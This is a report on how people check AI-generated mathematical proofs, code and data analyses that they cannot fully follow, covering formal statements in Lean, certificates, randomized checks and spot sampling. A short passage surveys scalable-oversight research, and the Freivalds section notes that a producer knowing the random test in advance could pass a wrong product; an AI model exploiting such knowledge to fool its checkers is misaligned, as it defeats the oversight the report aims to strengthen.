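# Checking AI-generated work that the checker cannot fully follow

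## What it means to check work you cannot fully follow

AI systems now write mathematical proofs, computer programs and scientific analyses that are too long or too deep for the people responsible for them to follow in full. In this report, the checker is the person who still has to decide whether the work is correct. The claim is the exact statement that the work has to establish, as distinct from the argument for it.

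On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to the proof, a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the velocity becomes infinite, in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling the question. About ten thousand software agents produced the argument in eighty-eight hours. It consists of 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof mechanically. Shortly afterwards, Gamburd (2026) noted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that nobody had publicly reported reading the whole text. Suppose a member of the prize committee can follow forty of the pages closely, recognises the outline of another fifty, and gets lost in the rest, but still has to either sign off on the proof or refuse.

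Mathematics is the favourable case because Lean can check formal proofs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems, most of them in computing. Of these, 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to repeat a run.

### Belief, trust, verification and understanding

"Accepting" a result can mean several different things. Take the statement that the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. One pupil may simply believe it, for no reason they could name. Another may believe it because a teacher said so. This pupil is trusting a source, and their reasons are about the teacher, such as that she knows arithmetic and isn't joking. A third pupil may verify the statement by adding up the hundred numbers one by one.

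*The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) contrasts adding up the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one with a method that leads to understanding. The pupil writes the numbers in order, then writes them backwards underneath, and each of the hundred columns adds up to 101. The two rows together make 100 × 101 = 10,100, and one row is half of that. Unlike adding the numbers one by one, this shows the pupil why the total had to be 5,050 and how to find the total for the first thousand numbers, or for the first *n*, which is *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

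*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) points out that when mathematicians could confirm a proof only by reading it, they gained some understanding along the way. Mechanical checking lets them confirm a proof without gaining that understanding. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program, solved one Olympiad geometry problem in more than a hundred steps. A computer can check these steps easily, but the program's developers called many of them "extremely tedious to a human reader".

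How much it matters that a checker cannot fully follow a proof depends on what the proof is for. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) treats verifying a result, explaining it and absorbing it into the field as separate stages. He argues that mathematicians should regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even after formal verification. This standard concerns what mathematicians should publish and reward. A checker has to decide only whether the work establishes the claim, and can sometimes confirm that it does without knowing why the claim is true. Understanding still helps, because someone who sees why a result should hold will often notice a wrong step sooner.

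The line between trust and verification is especially sharp in mathematics. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came out in Lean without a readable paper. Responding to the proof in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede write that proofs have a special standing because a reader can, in principle, check one alone and so need not take anybody's word for the result. In practice, many readers may be unable to check a given proof themselves.

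### Following an argument with closed boxes

A checker can follow some of the work and take the rest on trust. The checker can confirm that each step of an argument follows from earlier ones while using some results without looking at how they were obtained. A result used this way is a black box.

Suppose the owner of a flat wants to put a large aquarium against the living-room wall, and somebody offers this argument that the floor will hold:

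1. The tank holds 300 litres, according to the manufacturer.
2. A litre of water weighs one kilogram, so the water weighs 300 kilograms.
3. The glass, stand and gravel weigh another 80 kilograms, according to the shop.
4. The full aquarium therefore weighs 380 kilograms.
5. A structural engineer has calculated that the floor along that wall will bear 500 kilograms, so it will bear the aquarium.

The owner cannot repeat the engineer's calculation and has never weighed the stand, so both are black boxes. The owner can check that 300 and 80 make 380, that 380 is less than 500, and that the list leaves out nothing heavy. The owner can also see that the figures could be off by a combined 120 kilograms before the conclusion failed. A mistake by the engineer might be that large, but a mistake about the gravel would hardly matter.

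This check shows that the floor will hold if the manufacturer, the shop and the engineer are right. The conclusion remains conditional until someone opens the boxes or finds good reason to rely on them. The checker also needs to know exactly what each box delivers. If the engineer's figure of 500 kilograms applied to a load spread over the whole room, the floor could still give way even though the engineer made no mistake and the sums were correct, because step 5 would rely on a result the engineer never gave. The owner could catch that error by reading the engineer's conclusion carefully, without understanding the calculation behind it.

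In a long proof, the boxes are mostly lemmas, intermediate results that later steps use. If one lemma contains nearly all the difficulty, a reader who has checked only how the lemmas fit together still knows little about whether the proof is correct.

### Surveyability and the four colour theorem

Half a century ago, mathematicians and philosophers argued over a proof of the four colour theorem that had parts they could not inspect. The theorem states that four colours suffice to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) recounts its history. Alfred Kempe announced a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a flaw in it eleven years later, but Kempe's strategy remained useful. The strategy is to assume that some map needs five colours and consider the smallest such map. A mathematician lists configurations,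 which are small arrangements of regions, such that at least one must occur in that map. The mathematician then shows that each configuration can be removed, the rest of the map coloured with four colours, and the configuration put back without needing a fifth. If this works for every configuration on the list, the smallest five-colour map cannot exist.

Kempe's short list contained a case that failed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced a much longer list to 1,482 configurations and had computers at the University of Illinois check each one. Two years later, Haken said the computer could print the proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" (quoted in Gamburd).

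The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko published the best-known objection in 1979. As Secco and Pereira (2017) reconstruct it in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, Tymoczko started from three features of a traditional proof:

- It convinces.
- It is surveyable: a human reader can go through it and check it as a whole.
- It is formalisable: one could write it out as a series of purely logical steps.

Tymoczko accepted that the four colour proof is convincing and can be formalised, but denied that it is surveyable, because nobody could work through the computer's calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians were relying on the machine, and their confidence in it rested on experience, much as a physicist's confidence in an instrument does. He concluded that an experiment had entered mathematics, that the theorem would be the first known from experience (a posteriori), and that anyone who accepted it had changed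 the meaning of "proof".

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If I cannot follow a good mathematician's complicated argument, I may have reason to worry that it contains a mistake, but my difficulty does not make it a proof in some new sense. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed that the proof has an empirical element but denied that this was new, because calculation has one whether a person or a machine does it. Appel's story about an early presentation of the result fits their point. Listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, and those under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation was. In 2008 Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem is known a posteriori, but held that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a human's.

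Teller seems to be right about the word "proof". But Teller treats whether the work contains a mistake as a separate matter, and determining that is the checker's entire job.

Secco and Pereira take a more useful distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if a reader can verify it step by step, and globally surveyable if a reader can grasp why those steps are enough to prove the theorem. Anyone who has understood Kempe's strategy can see why it is enough to deal with 1,482 configurations, but nobody is going to deal with them all by hand. The proof is therefore globally but not locally surveyable. The aquarium's owner is in the same situation on a much smaller scale. A proof can be globally surveyable even when machines helped to find it. Gamburd reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge worked with machine assistance on the same fluid problem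 that OpenAI took up, and that Buckmaster explained their main ideas to Tao in a half-hour telephone call.

Teller's reply also depended on the computer using the same methods of proof as people do, which Appel and Haken's program did. Duede and Davey argue in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that the program merely automated human forms of mathematical reasoning, and that the two mathematicians therefore did gain a priori knowledge from it. The same defence cannot be made for a large language model, because its inner workings are opaque. Duede and Davey argue that attaching a proof checker that automates human ways of checking would make such knowledge possible again.

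Doubts about the correctness of the four colour theorem faded, and mathematicians immediately accepted a 1997 proof that cut the list to 633 configurations. But some still want an explanation. Carsten Thomassen, a member of the group that posted another computer proof in March 2026, with 8,202 configurations, told Quanta Magazine that he would still like a proof without a computer. Kempe's failed proof gave mathematicians a colour-swapping technique that they still use. This history supports the argument in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Proof* (2026) that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematics.

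### Relying on experts

Experts depend on results they cannot check far more often than the four colour dispute might suggest. The philosopher John Hardwig gave the standard description of this dependence in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argues that a layperson can rationally believe something because they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The layperson may be unable to repeat, judge, or even understand the expert's inquiry.

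Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors on particles with a property called charm. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data. Five groups then analysed it, measuring 300,000 events to isolate 47. Many of the authors could not have said how a given number in the paper came about, and none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require, because they were all experimentalists. Hardwig offers two answers to the question of who knows the result, and lets the reader choose. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without holding the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows the result.

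Hardwig holds that B's reasons are evidence only for A's competence, not for the result itself. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this but accepts the rest of Hardwig's account. The disagreement makes little difference to a checker, because on either view B's reasons are worth something only if A's are. Hardwig insists that a chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence.

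### When the source is a machine

In Hardwig's account, a layperson (B) can judge an expert (A) by looking at A's training and asking other experts about A's work. B can also consider whether A stands to gain from the answer, is hiding a mistake, or is protecting colleagues. A has a reason to avoid serious errors and fraud, because either can damage A's career.

Most of this does not apply when an AI system produced the work. The system has no career to lose. Its developer has a reputation to protect, but also, as Tao observes of the industry, a financial interest in achievements it can publicize. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines a system that writes a hundred papers a day. Mathematicians learn which human authors are reliable, but this doesn't help them tell apart a hundred papers from the same source, so they have to suspect every paper equally.

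There may also be no one at the end of the chain of reliance who has checked the work. Tao reports that a public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős contains dozens of AI-generated proofs. No expert has yet vouched for a substantial number of them, and several of the people who submitted them said they were not qualified to check them. The supply has since grown with OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October 2026. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to the release, arguing that proof is a social process.

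An AI system's record can be measured under controlled conditions, which is rarely possible with a human expert. The First Proof project gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online, and experts refereed the answers. Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system, using models publicly available in late May 2026. No single system can have solved more than seven, and some may have solved far fewer. Newer models will have different scores, but any such score describes performance across a set of problems. It helps a checker decide how suspicious to be at the start, but doesn't show whether a particular proof is correct.

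AI safety researchers face the same difficulty when they train and supervise these systems, and they call the study of how people can supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge well unaided "scalable oversight". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions that show how the problem has widened from a shortage of human time to include a shortage of ability. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues wanted to make a limited amount of human supervision go further in training. By 2022 Bowman and colleagues were describing the supervision of systems that might outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists methods that include adversarial protocols, dividing a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make, and supervising the steps of reasoning as well as the final answer. *Towards Scalable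 Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks beyond any single expert, and estimates a system's accuracy partly from experts who can say only that a particular answer is wrong. Progress has come in limited settings, and as of October 2026 *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such a protocol in production.

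### The checker's questions

The committee member with the 166 pages has a series of questions to answer. Their order matters, because a mistake on an early one can waste all the work done on the rest.

1. What exactly does the work claim, and is it what people wanted to know? A flawless proof of a slightly different statement is worth nothing to the committee.
2. Does some test of the claim cost much less than going through the argument?
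3. How do the parts depend on one another, which of them can stay closed, and which contain the real difficulty?
4. Which steps can a computer check?
5. Can other AI systems find errors in the work, and what reason is there to believe their reports?
6. How much of the checker's confidence comes from the evidence, and how much from fluent writing or the name of the company?
7. Given what would happen if the work turned out to be wrong, has the checking gone far enough to sign?

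## Establishing exactly what the work claims

Every later check compares the work with a claim, so the committee member has to settle what the 166 pages claim before testing anything else. This usually takes little work, because a claim tends to be far shorter than the argument for it. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one sentence: if *n* is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) recount in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean code to prove it. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) points out that once Lean has checked such a proof, a person has to verify only that the Lean statement expresses the theorem. The essay adds that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof, because readers will think the question is settled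 and stop looking.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who is formalising a more modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, shows how easily a statement can go wrong in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. The example is one line of Lean:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

Suppose someone tries to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by writing that, for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ does not equal *c*ⁿ. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0. If *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0 and *n* is 3, both sides equal 0. Requiring *a* and *b* to be greater than 0 would fix it.

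Lean compiles the false line because compiling a statement shows only that it is properly formed. No proof of the line would compile, so anyone who tried to prove it would soon find the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone adds the missing condition but types *n* = 4 instead of *n* ≥ 3. Fermat proved that case, and Lean would accept a proof of it, but the proof would not cover exponents such as 3, 5 and 7.

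### Papers whose Lean code proves something else

Buzzard asks four questions about AI-generated Lean code. The first, before whether the code compiles, is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. This question became urgent in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, around 45% of them with Lean code. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

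By November, Buzzard had reported in the Xena post that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an inequality in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The paper claims it in every dimension and characteristic and for every residue field, but the main theorem in the accompanying code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" beside the paper could easily think that Lean had checked the whole conjecture. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) suspected the same problem in the release's document on the homotopy hypothesis, which connects the study of shapes with algebra.

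Paper 194 may still be correct. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard has the impression that the company published while some formalisations were incomplete. A missing theorem is also fairly easy to notice, but it is harder to spot an extra assumption or a slightly different definition in a theorem that does appear in the code. Avigad and colleagues, seven specialists in formalisation, write that many of the paper-and-code pairs in the release diverge in subtle or significant ways, though they give no count. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised research, carries a general warning that people still need to check that the code matches the paper, even where Lean has accepted the proofs.

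### When the claim itself is long

A formal statement depends on the definitions of its terms, so those definitions are part of the claim. For Fermat's Last Theorem, they are all in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, which human experts check carefully. For more advanced mathematics, somebody may have to write the definitions first. Stating the Hodge conjecture, one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, requires several definitions that Mathlib lacks. One formal statement of it, proposed in 2026 for a Google DeepMind collection, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

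*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements of the seven Clay problems, includes a different attempt at stating the Hodge conjecture, and its definitions contained errors. In September 2026 Buzzard showed that one error left every space in the statement without any points. The statement was therefore vacuously true, just as "every unicorn in this room is blue" is true because there are no unicorns in the room. Fixing only that error would have made the statement false, because a second definition was too loose. The collection's version of P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, also had an error. Its encoding made every problem count as quickly checkable, which would have made the answer "no" easy to prove. The maintainers have fixed that error and now warn that the Hodge statement is incomplete.

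The classification of finite simple groups is even harder to state precisely. Groups describe symmetry, and the theorem lists the simple groups from which all finite groups are built. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean version of about 43.1 million lines. According to Buzzard, the file with the final statement draws on more than 250,000 lines, of which around 5,600 contain the crucial definitions. A checker can therefore establish what the theorem claims by reading those 5,600 lines, about one for every 7,700 in the proof.

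Those 5,600 lines are still difficult. Among other things, they define the sporadic groups, 26 exceptions that fit into none of the list's regular families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and he considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If a slip had replaced one sporadic group with a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and Lean should have rejected any proof. But if a slip had added an extra group, every finite simple group would still be on the list, and Lean could still accept the proof.

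### The dispute over forced Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) opens with the claim that the equations can develop a singularity in finite time. Further down, it specifies that the fluid starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth external force, and that the proof establishes statements C and D of the official problem. Charles Fefferman wrote that problem for the Clay Institute in 2000, and proving any one of its four statements would settle it. Under A and B, a fluid with no external force always keeps flowing smoothly, while under C and D the flow can break down and a force may act on it.

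That September, Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking about fluids without a force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but that the main problem for the equations was still open. Three other mathematicians had just proved that OpenAI's singularity disappears if the force is removed. So the result met the official wording but did not answer the question most specialists cared about. Liu (2026) records in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a proof of breakdown without a force in November 2026.

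People also questioned whether the Lean code matched OpenAI's paper. In September, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) listed this comparison as part of a review that mathematicians had not yet finished. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) described mismatches in detail in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. For example, Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper bounds the derivatives of one function up to order *m* using derivatives of another up to order *m* + 4. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs derivatives up to order *m* + 5. The Lean proof of a bound on the effect of pressure also uses a different argument from the paper's and arrives at a different formula.

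Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in lemmas and their proofs, although Liu describes the dispute as being over whether the formal statement captures the informal one. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and do not claim that the paper's own argument is wrong. Avigad and colleagues also have little doubt that the result is correct, although they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible.

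Such mismatches arise because an AI system translating a proof usually revises its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process requires the code to follow the original argument. Bastounis and colleagues tested this with the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. The code therefore confirmed the theorem but not the proof ChatGPT was asked to translate. Likewise, a mathematician can rely on OpenAI's main theorem because Lean checked it, but anyone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere has to check the paper's version separately.

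### A procedure for pinning down the claim

The committee member can avoid most of these problems by doing four things before reading the argument.

1. Restate the claim in your own words, working from the exact theorem and not from the announcement. For OpenAI's result this might be: "There is a smooth force that makes a fluid, starting at rest, reach unlimited speed in finite time." Someone who writes this sentence is unlikely to forget the force. A checker who cannot read Lean could ask an AI system to put the code into English, but Bastounis and colleagues warn that the new translation needs checking too. They also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. That is a result about all possible texts, and a careful reader may still manage the one at hand.

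2. List the definitions and assumptions. Here the list includes three dimensions, a fluid that cannot be compressed, and the meaning of "smooth". In Lean, the checker follows each term back until it reaches a definition in Mathlib or another source that experts have checked.

3. Try trivial and extreme cases. With no force, a fluid at rest can simply stay at rest, so this theorem cannot settle the unforced problem. The checker should also look for a cheap way to make the statement true. In *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, the maintainers removed a combined statement that at least one of Fefferman's four options holds. If a force can never break the flow, then neither can a force of zero, so one of the options has to be true whatever fluids do. The proof needs no fluid dynamics. The maintainers now ask anyone who changes a statement to add a test showing that it is not trivially provable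 or refutable.

4. Compare the claim with a statement that somebody else wrote independently. Fefferman's wording requires that no smooth solution with finite energy exists for all time. Producing one flow that breaks down is therefore not enough, because another flow might start in the same way under the same force and stay smooth. OpenAI's paper includes a lemma to rule this out. For the finite simple groups, Höhn (2026) offers some material for a comparison in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, which constructs fifteen of the sporadic groups. A checker could try to prove in Lean that these are the same groups as Axiom's. The comparison is worth much less if one author copied from the other, or if the same AI system wrote both versions and misunderstood the problem in the same way each time.

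### A program and a data analysis

The same procedure works outside mathematics. Suppose a charity wants a program that removes duplicates from its mailing list so that no donor receives two letters. An AI system delivers the program with a proof that no address appears twice in the output. A program that deleted the entire list would also meet this requirement. The charity also needs to require that every address on the old list appears on the new one, and that no other address does.

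The definition of "the same address" also matters. If every character has to match, "12 High Street" and "12 High St." remain separate entries, and the donor who lives there still gets two letters. A father and daughter who both donate from one address are another useful test case, because the program would keep only one entry, so one of them would get no letter. The charity could ask the person who posts the letters to describe the right list without seeing the specification. That person would probably write about donors, whereas the specification is about addresses.

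Suppose a hospital asks an AI system whether text-message reminders help it waste fewer appointments. Of 1,000 patients who received reminders, 70 missed their appointment, compared with 100 of 1,000 who received none. The system reports that reminders cut missed appointments by 30%. The hospital observed only that 7% of one group and 10% of the other missed an appointment. Attributing that difference to the reminders assumes the groups were otherwise alike, and they may not have been if the hospital sent reminders only to patients who had given it a mobile number.

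The hospital should also ask what counts as "missed". If the analysis leaves out cancellations, it would count zero missed appointments even if every patient cancelled five minutes beforehand and every slot went unused. The hospital originally asked about wasted appointments, so the analysis has to count late cancellations too.

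## Finding a check that costs less than the work

The committee member should first look for a way to test the claim without reading the 166 pages. Some claims take seconds to test, even when the answer took years to find.

Suppose someone asks you to write 8,051 as a product of two smaller whole numbers. You could try dividing it by each prime in turn, but the first 22 would fail before 83 worked, giving 83 × 97. If a friend gives you 83 and 97, you can confirm them with one multiplication, however your friend found them. The difference grows with larger numbers. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes, which a computer can multiply in a split second but which are practically impossible to recover from their product. Cook concludes that an unreliable AI system is tolerable for tasks like this because wrong answers are easy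 to detect.

Finding an answer takes more work than checking one because it requires a search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who can test candidates can in principle find a solution by testing one after another, but there may be far too many to get through. Whether some cleverer method can always avoid that search is the P versus NP question, which is still open. The gap between finding and checking can shrink for particular problems. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size, although checking a proposed solution is quick. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of this hypothesis, and the blog Computational Complexity (2026) has discussed what follows if the proofs are correct.

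### Certificates

A certificate is extra information that lets a checker confirm a result with far less effort than it took to find. The numbers 83 and 97 are a certificate for the claim that 8,051 is not prime.

Often the certificate is something the producer has to supply in addition to the answer. Suppose a program reports that 21 is the largest whole number that divides both 1,071 and 462. You can easily confirm that 21 divides both, since 1,071 = 51 × 21 and 462 = 22 × 21, but perhaps a larger number does too. The program can rule that out with one more line:

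7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21

Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 also divides 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071, which equals 21, so it cannot be larger than 21. You can follow this without knowing the method that produced the 7 and the 3.

Some yes-or-no questions have a certificate for either answer. Suppose a couple wants to seat their wedding guests at two tables so that nobody sits with a person they have quarrelled with. If this is possible, a seating plan proves it. If it is impossible, there is always a ring of an odd number of guests in which each has quarrelled with the next. For example, if Ann, Bea and Carl have all quarrelled with each other, two of them must share a table. If a program answers only "impossible", the couple must trust it or try the arrangements themselves, so they should ask for the ring as well. A formal proof in Lean is also a certificate, because a computer can check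 it much faster than anyone could find it.

### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Alpöge had used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches, squeezes or flips space near a given point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. But nothing can undo a map that sends two points to the same place, because you can't tell from the result which point it came from. A counterexample therefore needs a constant,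 non-zero determinant and two points that the map sends to the same place.

Alpöge's map turns the numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into *A*, *B* and *C*:

*A* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*B* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*C* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Anyone who can handle fractions can check the two points. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing *x* or *y* vanishes, which leaves *A* = −1/4, *B* = 0 and *C* = 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* equal −1/2, so:

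*A* = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

*B* = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

*C* = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Both points land on (−1/4, 0, 0).

Checking the determinant takes more work. The checker differentiates *A*, *B* and *C* with respect to each of *x*, *y* and *z*, arranges the nine results in a grid, and calculates the grid's determinant. Where *x*, *y* and *z* are all 0, almost all the terms are 0 and the determinant is −2. To show that it is −2 everywhere, the checker has to multiply out the determinant without substituting numbers and see that every term containing *x*, *y* or *z* cancels. This is tedious by hand, but Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short Mathematica code for verifying the example. By 21 July, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz's *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) had confirmed the determinant and the shared image in Isabelle,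 a proof checker like Lean.

A checker without algebra software could instead calculate the determinant at a random point whose coordinates are whole numbers from 1 to a million. If the determinant were not always −2, its difference from −2 would be a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 18, which can be zero at no more than 18 in every million of these points. Getting −2 at a single random point is therefore strong evidence that the determinant is always −2.

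None of these checks requires knowing how anyone thought of the map. Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives a formula by which 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must be zero, whereas a polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients. A blind search would therefore be very unlikely to succeed. Tao also explains why several points share an image. A product of three factors can be split into one factor and the other two in three ways, and the map in effect sends all three splittings to the same product. A third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), does also land on (−1/4, 0, 0). People had verified the result before this explanation appeared. The counterexample settles the conjecture only in three or more dimensions, and Liu notes that experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

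### The Hadamard matrix of order 668

Three weeks later, on 12 August, Alpöge and two collaborators announced another result they had obtained with Claude's help. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows are orthogonal, meaning that they agree in exactly half of their places. This one has order 4:

```
+ + + +
+ - + -
+ + - -
+ - - +
```

Mathematicians conjecture that a Hadamard matrix exists for every order divisible by 4. Since 2005, the smallest order without a known example had been 668. The announcement gave matrices for 668 and for the eleven other missing orders below 2,000.

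In a Hadamard matrix of order 668, each of the 668 × 667 / 2 = 222,778 pairs of rows must agree in exactly 334 places. Checking every pair takes about 149 million sign comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues verified all twelve matrices this way, using matrix multiplication (*Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*, 2026).

The announcement was a string of signs and a short program that assembles them, with no explanation of how the signs were found. Egan and colleagues had to work out the structure from the matrices. The matrix of order 668 is built from four sequences of 166 signs, with a border four signs wide. Someone who guessed this design would still have had 2⁶⁶⁴ ways to choose the signs, a 200-digit number.

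*New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) reports that some colleagues were annoyed by "one-tweet mathematics", where the social media post basically is the mathematical object. The complaint makes sense for readers who hoped to learn a method. But the post serves a checker very well, because it contains everything needed to confirm the claim without trusting Alpöge or Claude.

### Freivalds' algorithm

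Multiplying matrices of order 668 takes little computation, but larger matrices take much more. The schoolbook method needs a billion multiplications (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000) for two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check such a product without redoing the multiplication. Suppose an AI system has multiplied matrices *A* and *B* and reports the answer *C*.

1. Toss a coin 1,000 times and write down a column *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones.
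2. Multiply *B* by *r*, which gives a new column, and then multiply *A* by that column.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Compare the columns from steps 2 and 3. If they differ anywhere, *C* is wrong. If they agree, start again with new coin tosses.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes only a million multiplications, and each round does it three times, for a total of three million.

For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system reports 51 instead of 50. If the coin flips give *r* = (1, 0), steps 2 and 3 both produce (19, 43), and the checker misses the error. If they give *r* = (0, 1), step 2 produces (22, 50) and step 3 produces (22, 51), so the checker catches it.

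A round misses a wrong product at most half the time. Suppose one entry of *C* is wrong and every coin toss is fixed except the one for that entry's column. Changing that toss from 0 to 1 adds the entry's error to the difference between the two results, so the results cannot match for both values of the toss. The probability that twenty rounds all miss is at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is below one in a million. Twenty rounds take 60 million multiplications, 6% of the number the schoolbook method needs, and they never reject a correct product.

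The checker has to toss the coins after receiving *C*, because a person or system that knew *r* in advance could produce a wrong matrix that passed.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

Each of Freivalds' random columns combines about half the entries of *C*, so the check has a good chance of catching a single wrong entry. In a spot check, by contrast, the checker looks closely at some randomly chosen items and leaves most of the work unexamined.

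If a share *p* of the items is wrong, each item picked at random is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* random items from a large collection include at least one wrong one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose an AI system has typed 20,000 old library cards into a catalogue, and 5% of the entries contain a mistake. A librarian who compares 59 random entries with their cards will find at least one mistake with 95% probability. If only 1% of the entries are wrong, the librarian needs to compare 299 to have the same chance. Finding no mistakes in 59 entries is good evidence that fewer than 5% are wrong, but dozens or hundreds of mistakes could remain.

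Checking a random sample works for a collection of separate items, where a mistake in one doesn't affect the others, but not for a chain of reasoning, where one mistake can invalidate the conclusion. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and one contains a fatal error. Reading 50 random steps gives only a 5% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires reading 950. Many pieces of work contain both separate items and a chain of reasoning. In a report with 300 references and one central argument, a checker can sample the references but has to go through all of the argument.

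Physical products can depend on every part in the same way. The comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a 2024 essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, include the example of an expensive product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. When the product fails, the worker who built a backup connector still can't tell whether the connector was at fault.

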